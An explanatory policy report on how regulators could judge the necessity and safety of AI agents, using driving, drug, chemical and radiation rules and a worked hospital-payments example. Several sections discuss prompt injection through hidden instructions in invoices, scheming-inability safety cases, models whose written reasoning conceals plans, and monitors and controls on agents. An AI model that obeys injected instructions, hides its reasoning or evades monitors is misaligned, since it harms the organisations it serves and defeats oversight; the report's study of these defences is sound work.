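The UK act focuses more on who is responsible. A company must take responsibility for how the car drives before the government authorises the feature, and the authorisation specifies where and under what circumstances the car may use it. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives, but the company faces fines and can lose its authorisation. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

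The UN regulation, which many countries in Europe and Asia apply, began in 2021 by allowing cars to drive themselves, in practice, only in motorway traffic jams. They could go no faster than 60 kilometres an hour, and only on roads that ban pedestrians and have a barrier between the two directions. The speed limit rose to 130 kilometres an hour in 2023. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must slow down and stop. UN members have since drafted a regulation that isn't restricted to motorways and would require a safety case.

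All three allow more autonomy as the evidence grows. California removes the driver in stages, and the UN began with the easiest roads. A developer of AI agents could take either approach, by gradually reducing how often a person checks the agent or by first limiting it to small payments to familiar suppliers.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the crash as a collision with the side of the car, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

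Pulling over was a safety feature, because driverless cars need some way to reach a safe condition without a person, and leaving the traffic lane is sensible after most minor collisions. But no fallback, not even stopping, is safe in every situation. An agent that stops halfway through updating a hospital's payment records might leave them in a worse state than if it had finished. A reviewer should therefore test an agent's fallback as carefully as its normal work.

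Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV says it saw only video that ended with the car's first stop, and learned of the dragging later from another agency. Cruise says it showed the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that Cruise meant to play the full video but that a poor internet connection probably interfered. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it by then. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, among other things.

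On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for testing without a driver, partly because, it said, Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a driver. Because the permits came in stages, the state could withdraw permission for the level of autonomy it no longer trusted without ending the programme.

Cruise later paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency for incomplete crash reports, $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report, and $112,500 to the state utilities commission. These sums were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise, and losing its permits hurt the company much more. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, though it cited cost and competition.

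With both Boeing's test result and Cruise's video, the company had the crucial fact, and the regulator could judge the product only by what the company chose to point out. The UK act tries to deal with this by making it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify information relevant to the safety of a self-driving vehicle. Senior managers can be guilty too, and the penalties are heavier if the offence leads to a death or serious injury. An AI law could include a similar offence and require companies to report bad results even when the regulator hasn't asked for them.

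A regulator also needs its own access to the records. The DMV eventually got the full video, which took a few minutes to watch. But the agents in the Hugging Face breach produced far too many messages for a person to read, so a developer handing over all such records would also have to tell the regulator where to look, or the regulator could be unable to find the part that matters.

### Models without an operating domain

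None of the three sets of driving rules requires a company to show that its car can drive everywhere. A frontier model has no equivalent of a city boundary or a speed limit, and releasing a general model for almost any purpose is roughly like claiming that a car can drive everywhere.

The finished product can have an operating domain if its supplier defines that domain by what the system can do rather than by what the work is about. A language model can't check whether a request is "related to invoices" nearly as reliably as a car can check its position against a map, but an ordinary program can check a payment. The domain for Design C might be payments of up to $10,000 to suppliers already on the hospital's list whose bank details haven't changed for 90 days. The program would send everything else to the clerk, and the model couldn't overrule the program.

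The nearest equivalent for the model itself is a list of the conditions under which the developer has tested it, including which tools it had and how long it ran unattended. A customer who used the model outside those conditions would have to supply the missing evidence. For instance, the supplier of Design C could rely on the developer's tests of how the model reads documents, but if the developer had never tested it handling money, the supplier would have to show that it could do so safely.

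Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure doesn't carry over to language models, because it depends on parts that fail at measurable rates and mostly for separate reasons. Someone can work out how to make a language model fail and then repeat the method 1,000 times in an afternoon.

The rule about single failures is much more useful, because it doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability. A reviewer would assume that a fraudster has hidden instructions in an invoice and that the model obeys them, then ask how much money the hospital could lose. If it could lose its whole account, the design fails, however rarely the trick works. A limit enforced by the bank would fix this, but adding a second copy of the same model to check the first wouldn't, since the same invoice might fool both.

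The standard of equal safety carries over to some products but not others. The hospital already has clerks who pay invoices, so the supplier can compare its product's mistakes with theirs. Aviation had decades of flights with two pilots to compare against, and the UK act uses a careful human driver as its standard. There is no obvious human comparison for thousands of agents working together for days, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, because no group of people has ever done that job.

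## How can a reviewer judge whether a feature is needed?

Officials already judge whether people need to use radiation, hazardous chemicals or personal data. Six existing rules could serve as models for a necessity test for AI:

| Field | What the applicant must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation (UK version) | The benefits outweigh the harm to health | A government minister |
| New drugs in Norway, until 1994 | The drug is medically justified and needed | The health director, later with a board |
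| Hazardous chemicals in the EU | No suitable alternative exists, and the benefits outweigh the risk | The European Commission |
| Risky pathogen research in the US, from 2017 | No equally effective method would answer the same question with less risk | The funding agency, after a review by the health department |
| Personal data in the EU | The stated purpose requires the data | The organisation itself, subject to regulators and courts |
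| Autonomous US weapons | Commanders keep "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", among other things | Senior defence officials |

### Radiation

The justification principle of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is that "any decision that alters the radiation exposure situation should do more good than harm."

The test for justifying a use of radiation is fairly easy to pass. *Justification of Practices, Including Non-Medical Human Imaging* (2014), a guide from the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, says the use must bring a net benefit but doesn't have to be the best option. Officials should consider alternatives that involve no radiation, but shouldn't refuse an application just because one exists. The guide also warns that radiation regulators are unlikely to have special expertise in judging benefits, so their decisions may reflect their personal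 views.

In 2026 the UK applied the test to a new small reactor designed by Rolls-Royce. The UK government's *Justification decision on the Rolls Royce SMR* sets out why the environment secretary found the reactor justified. The minister weighed benefits such as lower carbon emissions against the harm from radiation, waste and damage to the environment. The government had planned to consult the public on the proposed decision, but decided not to because it thought the evidence was clear.

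The nuclear industry's trade association had applied in July 2024, so this step took well over a year, and the reactor still needed other approvals. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), by an independent taskforce, recommended abolishing the step for new reactors of this common type because later stages of regulation already serve its purpose.

A net-benefit test would do little to limit an AI model's autonomy or generality, because a useful chatbot would pass even if one of its features were dangerous and pointless. The benefit test in the FRONTIER Act has the same weakness. The radiation test is better at stopping frivolous uses. For example, international standards treat adding radioactive material to toys or jewellery as unjustified.

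### Norway's need clause

Norway went much further with drugs. Under its "need clause", which Parliament passed in 1938 and which took effect in 1941, even a safe and effective drug could be refused approval if existing drugs already met the need (Hobæk and Lie, *Less Is More*, 2019). A new drug generally had to do something existing drugs couldn't, work better, or cost less.

The strictest decisions concerned cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics. Norway accepted three between 1965 and 1971, then rejected at least ten more by 1979. A new one had to be the best choice in some situation out of all antibiotics on the market, not just similar ones. Officials feared that easy access to new antibiotics would lead doctors to overuse them and so breed resistant bacteria. Those bacteria would harm people who had never taken the drug, much as an AI agent can harm people who never chose to use it.

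Brooks and Geyer (2016), in *Whatever happened to the Norwegian Medical Need Clause?*, report that Norway rejected about 40% of drug applications between 1981 and 1983. The need clause played a part in 60% of those rejections, or roughly a quarter of all applications. Officials assessed need first, so they didn't spend time evaluating the safety of drugs they would refuse anyway.

Doctors could still apply for a special licence to give a patient an unapproved drug. Officials granted 16,000 of these licences in 1977 and refused very few requests. Drugs supplied this way accounted for only 2.4% of national drug spending, but as much as 20% in some large hospitals. Either the clause kept out many drugs that patients needed, or doctors were getting around it.

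Norway gave up the clause in the early 1990s in order to join the European single market.

### Chemicals and viruses

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, requires companies to get authorisation to use certain very hazardous substances. Some can qualify by showing that they adequately control the risk. The rest must show that the benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. A company submits an analysis of alternatives, outsiders can submit their own evidence, and two expert committees advise the Commission.

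In 2016 the European Commission authorised a company to sell two lead chromate pigments for uses such as road markings and industrial paint. Sweden challenged the decision in court, arguing that safer pigments were already available. The EU's General Court annulled the authorisation in 2019, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2021. The company had to prove that no alternatives existed, so the Commission couldn't grant the authorisation while real doubt remained.

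The Commission had also required customers to use the pigments only where nothing else would perform well enough. The General Court took this as a sign that the Commission hadn't finished checking for alternatives. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by approving an agent for use "where human approval is impractical", which would leave each customer to decide whether the autonomy was needed. The rule is less strict in practice than it is as written, since the Commission has refused very few applications.

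The US adopted a similar test in 2017 for research that could make a dangerous virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists who wanted funding from the health department had to show that no feasible and equally effective method would answer the same question with less risk. In 2018 the department cleared two projects that could make bird flu spread more easily between mammals, but it didn't publish the reviews. By early 2023 it had reviewed only three projects. President Trump ordered a new policy in May 2025.

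Requiring an alternative to be "equally effective" is a weakness of this test. It rules out a safer method whose answer is almost as good, so a scientist can justify a large risk with a tiny improvement.

### Personal data

Under EU law, an organisation may use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. If the processing is likely to put people at high risk, the organisation must also assess in writing whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. It makes this assessment itself and normally has to consult the regulator only if the risk would remain high despite its safeguards, so many assessments are never checked by anyone outside the organisation.

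A case about train tickets shows how demanding a court can be when it does check whether something is needed. The French rail company SNCF Connect made online customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". A campaign group complained, but the French regulator closed the case. In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company didn't need this information to sell a ticket, because it could greet customers without referring to gender. The company also said that some night trains had carriages reserved for women, but this could justify asking only the people who booked those carriages.

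The same reasoning works well for AI permissions. If Design C needs to search the web for 40 unfamiliar suppliers a month, that doesn't justify leaving web access on for all 10,000 invoices.

### Autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires a special review of some weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces use it.

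It's unclear whether the review has ever taken place. In 2019 a department spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no weapon had met the criteria or every weapon that did had received a waiver. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises the updated directive for keeping the waiver, which is available in cases of "urgent military need".

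So under this rule, need is mainly a reason to skip the review. Officials don't have to find that a less autonomous weapon would be inadequate. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) explains that cyber weapons are exempt altogether because the department has other policies for them. An AI law with a similar exemption would leave out cybersecurity, the field in which agents caused the most trouble in 2026.

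The directive may soon change. A June 2026 presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days to update it and called for yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

### A procedure for AI

An AI regulator could combine the more useful parts of these rules in five steps:

1. State the purpose without naming the technology. The hospital's purpose might be "pay valid invoices within 30 days and don't pay forged ones". The reviewer should reject "pay invoices autonomously", since only an autonomous system could pass. The pathogen rule had this problem, because the scientists worded the question that the safer method had to answer.
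2. List the safer alternatives. These should include the current way of doing the job, a narrower model, and the proposed system with each risky feature turned off in turn. Other companies' products should count too, just as Norway compared a new antibiotic with everything on the market.
3. Test all the designs on the same tasks. For the hospital, these would be real invoices with some realistic forgeries mixed in.
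4. Compare what each feature adds. The reviewer would start from the safest design that does the job reasonably well, add one feature at a time, and ask whether the extra benefit outweighs the extra risk. A safer design that is slightly worse would then still count as an alternative.
5. Grant only the permissions the purpose needs. If the agent needs to read invoices from one folder, it shouldn't be able to open the rest of the hospital's files.

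The fifth step is the computer security principle of "least privilege", which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Reed and colleagues apply similar reasoning to agents. They argue that an organisation has to use technical means to restrict what an agent can do, because a policy for reviewing its decisions isn't enough.

Nuclear regulators also approve only some of the uses a technology could have. When the UK government (2010) found another reactor design justified, its decision didn't cover running the reactor on mixed oxide fuel, which contains plutonium, or reprocessing its spent fuel. An approval for an AI agent could similarly cover reading invoices and drafting payments but not sending money.

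An approval should also expire. Norway reassessed each drug after five years and could remove it if something better had become available. One expert whom Brooks and Geyer interviewed called this reassessment the most important part of the need clause. Five years would be far too long for AI, since a narrow model that fails today might succeed next year.

### The hospital's invoices

Here is how the procedure might work for the hospital's 10,000 monthly invoices, with invented figures throughout.

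In tests, Design A's narrow model can read 7,000 of the invoices. A clerk takes one minute to check and pay each of those, and four minutes for each of the other 3,000, which have to be entered by hand. Design B's general model drafts payments for all 10,000, and the clerk approves each in half a minute. (The earlier estimate of 167 hours assumed a full minute.) The reviewer also tests a mixed design and a version of Design C that can pay alone only up to $5,000, a cap that covers 90% of the invoices:

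| Design | Clerk's time per month | Paid without a clerk's approval |
|---|---|---|
| A: narrow model reads, clerk pays | 317 hours | $0 |
| Mixed: narrow model handles 7,000 invoices, general model handles 3,000, clerk approves all | 83 hours | $0 |
| B: general model drafts, clerk approves | 83 hours | $0 |
| C with a $5,000 cap | 8 hours | $15 million |
| C with no cap | 0 hours | $50 million |

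Design B saves 233 hours compared with Design A, but only 175 of them are due to the general model. The other 58 come from having a draft to approve, and an ordinary program could write drafts from the narrow model's data, so the mixed design takes no more of the clerk's time than Design B.

The hospital therefore needs a general model for only 3,000 of the 10,000 invoices. The mixed design seems safer, because a model that only extracts four fields can't follow instructions hidden in an invoice. But it reduces the risk by less than 70%, because a fraudster who knows how the system works could send an invoice in a strange format so that it goes to the general model.

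The reviewer next decides whether to let the agent pay without approval. Allowing this below the cap would save 75 hours of clerk time, worth $3,000 at $40 an hour. Suppose that ten forged invoices a month reach the draft payment stage and that the hospital never recovers money it sends to a fraudster. Nine of the invoices are below the cap and average $2,000, and the tenth is for $35,000.

If clerks catch half the forgeries, removing the clerks from invoices below the cap saves the hospital $3,000 a month in wages but adds $9,000 in fraud, so the feature fails. If they catch only one in ten, the extra fraud is $1,800 and the feature passes. The break-even catch rate is about 17%, so the reviewer has to measure how carefully the clerks read the drafts.

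Removing the cap would save another eight hours a month, or about $330. That isn't enough to justify removing it, because clerks would save an average of $350 a month even if they caught only one in 100 large forgeries.

The cap might work better combined with the other limits from the operating domain suggested earlier. Suppose the agent can pay up to $5,000, but only to listed suppliers whose bank details haven't changed recently. This covers 8,000 invoices and saves 67 hours, worth about $2,700. If these limits also block eight of the nine small forgeries, the extra fraud is $1,000 a month, even compared with clerks who would have caught half. Autonomy then passes the test, which it failed before with the same clerks.

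The agent uses web access to check 40 unfamiliar suppliers a month, which would take a clerk about three hours. But the agent could check 35 of them in a government register of companies, so access to the rest of the web saves only another 25 minutes a month. The reviewer should grant access only to the register.

These calculations use average losses, so they don't show that a feature is safe against a trick that a fraudster can repeat.

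### When a model has no single purpose

The hospital's purpose fits in a sentence, but the company that trained the general model can't say the same of its product.

One solution is to approve broad types of use, as the UK does in its radiation decisions. Those decisions cover a "class or type of practice", such as generating power with a certain design of reactor, and leave local effects to other regulators. An AI developer could likewise justify its model for reading business documents or writing software, and each supplier would then justify its own product.

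However, the test becomes less useful as the category gets broader. Almost any category will include some tasks that need a general model and many that don't. A developer could point to the tasks that need one to justify using it for the whole category.

It makes more sense to ask who needs each feature or subject that adds serious risk, such as knowledge of how to modify viruses. If only vaccine researchers need that knowledge, their need doesn't justify giving it to every customer, just as women-only carriages in the train ticket case didn't justify asking every passenger for a title.

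A system like Norway's special licences could allow some of the uses that nobody foresaw at the review. A customer with an unusual need could apply for a blocked feature. The regulator should track how often this happens, because if thousands of customers ask for the same feature and nearly all of them get it, the original refusal was probably a mistake.

### When the developer runs the comparison

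A developer that wants to sell Design C has little reason to make Design B look good. It could give Design B a clumsy approval screen, so that each payment takes the clerk two minutes rather than half a minute. Approval would then appear to take 333 hours a month instead of 83. The developer could also choose test invoices that the narrow model is bad at reading.

The reviewer can make this harder by choosing the invoices, keeping them secret until the test, and timing the clerks independently. Turning off one feature of the finished product is also harder to rig than building a separate alternative, because everything else stays the same.

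Competitors could also help. A company that sells a narrow invoice reader has a strong incentive to show that Design C is unnecessary, and it may know more about narrow models than the regulator does. REACH already lets outsiders submit evidence about alternatives. Competitors will exaggerate too, so the reviewer should run the same tests on their products instead of relying on their claims.

If the developer refuses to supply a version with the feature turned off, the reviewer should treat the need as unproven. The lead pigment rulings support this approach, since doubt about the alternatives counted against the applicant. But the rule should apply only when the developer could build the alternative at a reasonable cost. It would be unfair to reject a general model because the developer hadn't spent $100 million on training a narrower one for comparison.

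### Are markets better judges of need?

The most basic objection is that officials shouldn't judge need. The hospital knows its own invoices, and if it will pay for Design C, it presumably expects to gain from it. An official who has never worked in its accounts department is unlikely to know better. The IAEA warns that radiation regulators have no special competence in judging benefits, and this would apply at least as strongly to AI regulators, who would see products for every industry.

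Norway's experience gives this objection some support. Brooks and Geyer found that drug consumption kept rising while the need clause was in force. Some experts had predicted that abolishing it would raise the number of products from 2,200 to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few years, but the market grew only gradually. Norway did approve more close copies of existing drugs.

The clause may have worked better for antibiotics. Hobæk and Lie believe it encouraged doctors to prescribe them cautiously, a habit that has largely lasted. It's hard to say how much the clause contributed, since Norway also restricted some prescriptions to hospitals and gave doctors advice that didn't come from the drug industry. Norway could also be strict because companies kept developing drugs for larger countries. If every country had refused new cephalosporins, there might have been none to import when a patient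 needed one.

But a buyer's willingness to pay is good evidence of need only if the buyer bears the losses. If the hospital would bear the whole loss from a fraud, it has good reason to compare the clerk's wages with the likely losses, and a regulator could accept its decision to buy Design C as evidence of need. With web access, however, someone could hijack the agent and use it to attack another company. Most of the damage would fall on that company, so the hospital's willingness to pay is weak evidence that the benefit is worth the risk.

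Officials should therefore judge need only where a feature could seriously harm outsiders. Even then, they can use what customers would pay for the feature as evidence of its benefits. If hospitals would pay only an extra $100 a month for web access, the developer would struggle to argue that it is essential.

Giving officials this power can make their decisions hard to examine or challenge. Norway never defined "need", and its health director kept a definition out of the guidelines so that the experts could stay flexible. Companies couldn't see how officials had reached a decision, and they couldn't appeal against its substance. When Parliament revised the law in 1964, the health director argued that appeals made little sense because the board already included the country's best experts. Neighbouring countries later saw the clause as a trade barrier.

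An AI regulator with the same freedom could favour domestic companies or punish a developer that had annoyed the government. The regulator should have to publish its reasons, its test results and, after the decision, the test tasks. A developer whose product failed could then rerun the comparison and appeal to an independent body if it found errors.

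## How can a reviewer judge whether a feature is safe?

The hospital's agent passed the necessity test once it could pay only small invoices from familiar suppliers. That result depended on invented figures for how often the agent would pay the wrong party. For a real product, someone has to find out the true figures. Usually the developer first writes a safety case, and the reviewer then looks for flaws in it.

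### The parts of a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

- Scope: the exact system, its safeguards, who will use it, and how long the case stays valid.
- Objectives: what "safe enough" means. In their example, the system must have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
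- Arguments: the claims that together imply that the system meets the objectives.
- Evidence: the tests, records and expert opinions that support each claim.

A safety case differs from a set of test results because it includes arguments. A developer might report that its model failed 50 hacking tests. In a safety case, the developer would also have to explain why those failures mean that the model can't hack into a hospital's computers. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise, as under a justification requirement.

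Safety cases spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, because following design rules hadn't made companies think through the safety of the whole system. They suit a field where nobody is sure what the rules should be. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume in *From Principles to Rules* that regulators are better placed to judge a frontier developer's practices than to write detailed rules for it. But Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and some critics think they give false reassurance.

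### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

*Safety Cases* (2024) describes three main arguments a developer can make:

- Inability: the model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried.
- Control: the model can't cause the harm because of the safeguards around it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm but reliably behaves as its developer intends.

Design A has a strong inability argument against prompt injection, because its narrow model can't follow instructions. Design C's general model can, so its software supplier needs a different argument. The supplier could argue that the bank would refuse the fraudulent payment (control), or that the model always ignores instructions hidden in invoices (trustworthiness). The control argument is much easier to check, because a reviewer can try to get the bank to pay.

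*Safety Cases* expects developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, and finally on trustworthiness. The first stage may be nearly over for the most capable models.

### A real safety case under review

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and a basic awareness of its own situation to do that. Its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not meet these requirements.

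For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in DeepMind's argument that its model could not scheme. They found moderately good evidence that the model did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities those tasks tested in real use.

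The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth, and gave two examples in which nobody was hiding anything. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code, which sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes. That loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers counted as severe. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses above that threshold.

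DeepMind also assumed in its argument that people would oversee the model roughly as they oversee employees. It didn't specify how they would do this, or whether all of Google's roughly 185,000 staff might use the model. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to make a decision or had written it purely as research. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and thought its gaps were typical of the field.

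In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), some of the same people then tried to reuse DeepMind's case for a hypothetical robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its software. The case was of limited use to the company because a customer gets the model without the oversight inside Google. DeepMind's "inability argument" was arguably a control argument.

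The team drafted a new case that relied mainly on controls. It would be valid for three months, and any update to the model would suspend the agent's permission to add code until somebody had checked the new version. They listed 18 doubts that could undermine the draft and had settled only one. The unsettled doubts included the possibility that the agent would act faster than anyone could respond.

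The hospital's software supplier would have the same difficulty. Barrett and colleagues want developers to release each frontier model with material that customers can use in their own cases, including the conditions under which the safety claims about the model hold and the ways it is known to fail. Makers of safety-critical parts for cars and railways already do this.

### A safety case for Design C

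Suppose the software supplier wants approval for Design C with the limits from the previous section: payments of up to $5,000, only to listed suppliers whose bank details haven't changed recently, and web access only to the register of companies. The bank enforces the payment limits. It also refuses to pay anyone more than $20,000 a week without a clerk's code. The figures are invented.

The main claim is that, for the next six months, Design C will save the hospital more than it loses, can't lose a large sum to a fraudster, and won't harm anyone else. Six smaller claims support it:

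| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The case covers one fixed system | A record of the model version, instructions, tools and permissions | An update that nobody reported |
| 2. No payment outside the limits goes through without a clerk | The bank's settings, and 500 failed attempts to get round them | The agent can edit the list of suppliers |
| 3. Fewer than 1 in 8,000 payments goes wrong by accident | 24,000 real invoices with no mistakes, while clerks still make the payments | The invoices change |
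| 4. A dishonest supplier can get at most $20,000 before a clerk checks | The bank's weekly limit, tested with an agent that obeys every hidden instruction | One invoice makes the agent overpay many suppliers |
| 5. The agent can't contact anyone except the bank and the register | The network settings, and failed attempts to connect elsewhere | The tool that runs the agent's code has its own connection |
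| 6. Somebody will notice if any of this stops being true | Clerks find the mistakes that the reviewer plants among completed payments | The clerks stop reading carefully |

The 1 in 8,000 standard comes from the previous section's estimates. Letting the agent pay these 8,000 invoices a month saves about $2,700 in wages but adds $1,000 in fraud, which leaves $1,700. That is roughly the size of an average payment, so one mistake a month would cancel out the savings. The standard is a little too strict, because it assumes that clerks never make mistakes and that the hospital never gets any money back.

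The claims about the bank and the network are control arguments, so they would hold even if the model behaved badly. Only the claim about accidental mistakes depends on the model's competence.

A reviewer might find a flaw in the claim about dishonest suppliers, because the weekly limit applies to each supplier separately. If one invoice could make the agent overpay all 500 suppliers on the list, up to $10 million could leave the account in a week. Honest suppliers would return most of it, but the hospital might struggle to pay its staff in the meantime. The bank could fix this by also capping the total paid each day.

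### How many clean tests are enough?

To calculate the figure of 24,000 invoices, suppose that the agent gets each invoice wrong with probability *p* and that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. The chance of getting through *n* invoices without a mistake is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The reviewer wants the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result. By convention, this is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

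(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, so the system could still fail that often. At the hospital, that rate would mean eight wrong payments a month, costing about $13,600, or five times what the agent saves in wages.

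To get the bound down to 1 in 8,000, the agent must process 24,000 invoices without a mistake, or three months' worth. If it makes one mistake, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the test has to cover about 38,000 invoices, or nearly five months' worth.

Tests alone can't come close to showing that catastrophes are as unlikely as people want, and the same is true of aviation's one-in-a-billion target. To show with tests that it had met Buhl and colleagues' sample objective, a developer would need 30 million years of use without a catastrophe.

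The formula also assumes that the test invoices are a fair sample of the ones the agent will process later. A thousand near-identical invoices from one supplier don't count as a thousand independent tests. If the software supplier fixes a mistake, it has to start the test again with new invoices, because the fix may work only on the old ones.

### Testing what a model can do

In a dangerous-capability test, the reviewer gives the model a harmful task in a safe setting, such as breaking into a practice network. If the model succeeds, it has the ability, but it may fail only because the testers used poor instructions or tools. Buhl and colleagues' sample case therefore leaves a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and requires a new case once the model has used up that margin.

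METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete, which gives an idea of how much autonomy a developer could give it. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may take ten minutes.

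A regulator could use this measure to decide which models need closer review, since a model that fails at tasks longer than five minutes is unlikely to run a long cyberattack alone. But METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure is least useful for the models that most concern regulators.

A time horizon is also of little use for Design C. A clerk can enter an invoice in four minutes, which is well within the horizon of current models, but a 50% success rate would be disastrous for a hospital's payments. The reviewer needs to know whether the agent fails once in 8,000 invoices, and a time horizon doesn't measure that.

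### Testing an agent in a simulated workplace

A reviewer can use a simulated workplace to see how the whole system behaves, including its tools and permissions. Tuan and Sanyal generate tests for such a workplace from a formal description of a field's rules. For each rule, they write at least one case in which the agent should apply it and one in which the agent should spot a violation. If the rule contains a number, they add cases just above and below it. For Design C, these would include invoices for $4,999 and $5,001, and suppliers who had changed their bank details just before and after the cut-off.

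Tests from their method covered 48% of the applicable legal requirements, compared with 33% for a common method that invents customers of various types. However, their method had no statistically clear advantage over simply asking a language model to write test cases. A reviewer should therefore check which rules the tests cover, however sophisticated the method that produced them.

In a simulated workplace, the reviewer can also run tests that would be too dangerous in a real one, such as giving the agent an impossible task to see whether it breaks the rules. The simulation needs a secure boundary, as the July 2026 incidents showed.

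### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's activations, the internal signals it produces as it works. Some, for example, train small programs to recognise patterns in them that go with lying. This could expose a model that gives safe answers for bad reasons. But nobody yet understands a large model's internals well enough to guarantee how it will behave.

A simpler method is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. This reasoning sometimes contains a plan that the final answer doesn't mention. OpenAI now monitors everything its Astra model does, including its reasoning, and requires a test of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as intended) before more staff can use it.

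Reading a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable way to judge safety. OpenAI has reported that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. Even when the reasoning is easy to follow, it may leave out something that influenced the model. A reviewer can treat an alarming passage as strong evidence of a problem, but shouldn't treat the absence of one as strong evidence of safety.

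### Records of earlier use

Records of real use can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained to work for long periods. When a limited number of staff used it, it failed in ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows the model's work throughout and can stop it.

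OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of the earlier incidents. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low severity. This is useful evidence, though OpenAI built the safeguards after seeing these failures.

Outside reviewers also rely on a model's track record. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found several supporting claims weak. Its confidence rested partly on the fact that the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

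That is awkward for a rule that requires justification before release, because this evidence wouldn't exist yet. A developer can create some of it by starting with a few users, or by running the system alongside the people it might replace, as with Design C's three months of test invoices.

### What a reviewer can find with different access

How much a reviewer can find depends on what the developer lets them see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish several kinds of access:

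| Access | What the reviewer can do | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the written reasoning | Obvious dangerous abilities and weak safeguards |
| Some internals | See the probability of each possible next word, and retrain the model on chosen data | Abilities that the model's refusals hide, and better estimates of how often it misbehaves |
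| Full internals | Read and change the model's internal signals | Dangerous abilities and hidden behaviour that prompts miss entirely |
| Company documents | Read about the training data, internal tests and safeguards | Gaps in the developer's tests, and claims that its evidence doesn't support |

A reviewer who can see a model's output probabilities can partly get around the 3/*n* limit. If the model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 tries, the reviewer can read that probability directly, whereas queries alone may never produce the answer. This works less well for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, because there are too many possible sequences to check.

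Reviewers can find a bad argument by reading the documents, even if every test result is accurate. In another review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claims about the risks of AI automating AI research. METR questioned the use of staff surveys as evidence, because it had struggled to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys in its own research. It also pointed out that AI could substantially speed up this research before fully automating it, a possibility missing from Anthropic's argument.

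A reviewer with full access to a valuable model's internals could leak or reconstruct parts of it. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own computers and letting reviewers work through a controlled connection.

Reviewers also need time. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong, and they mostly find obvious problems.

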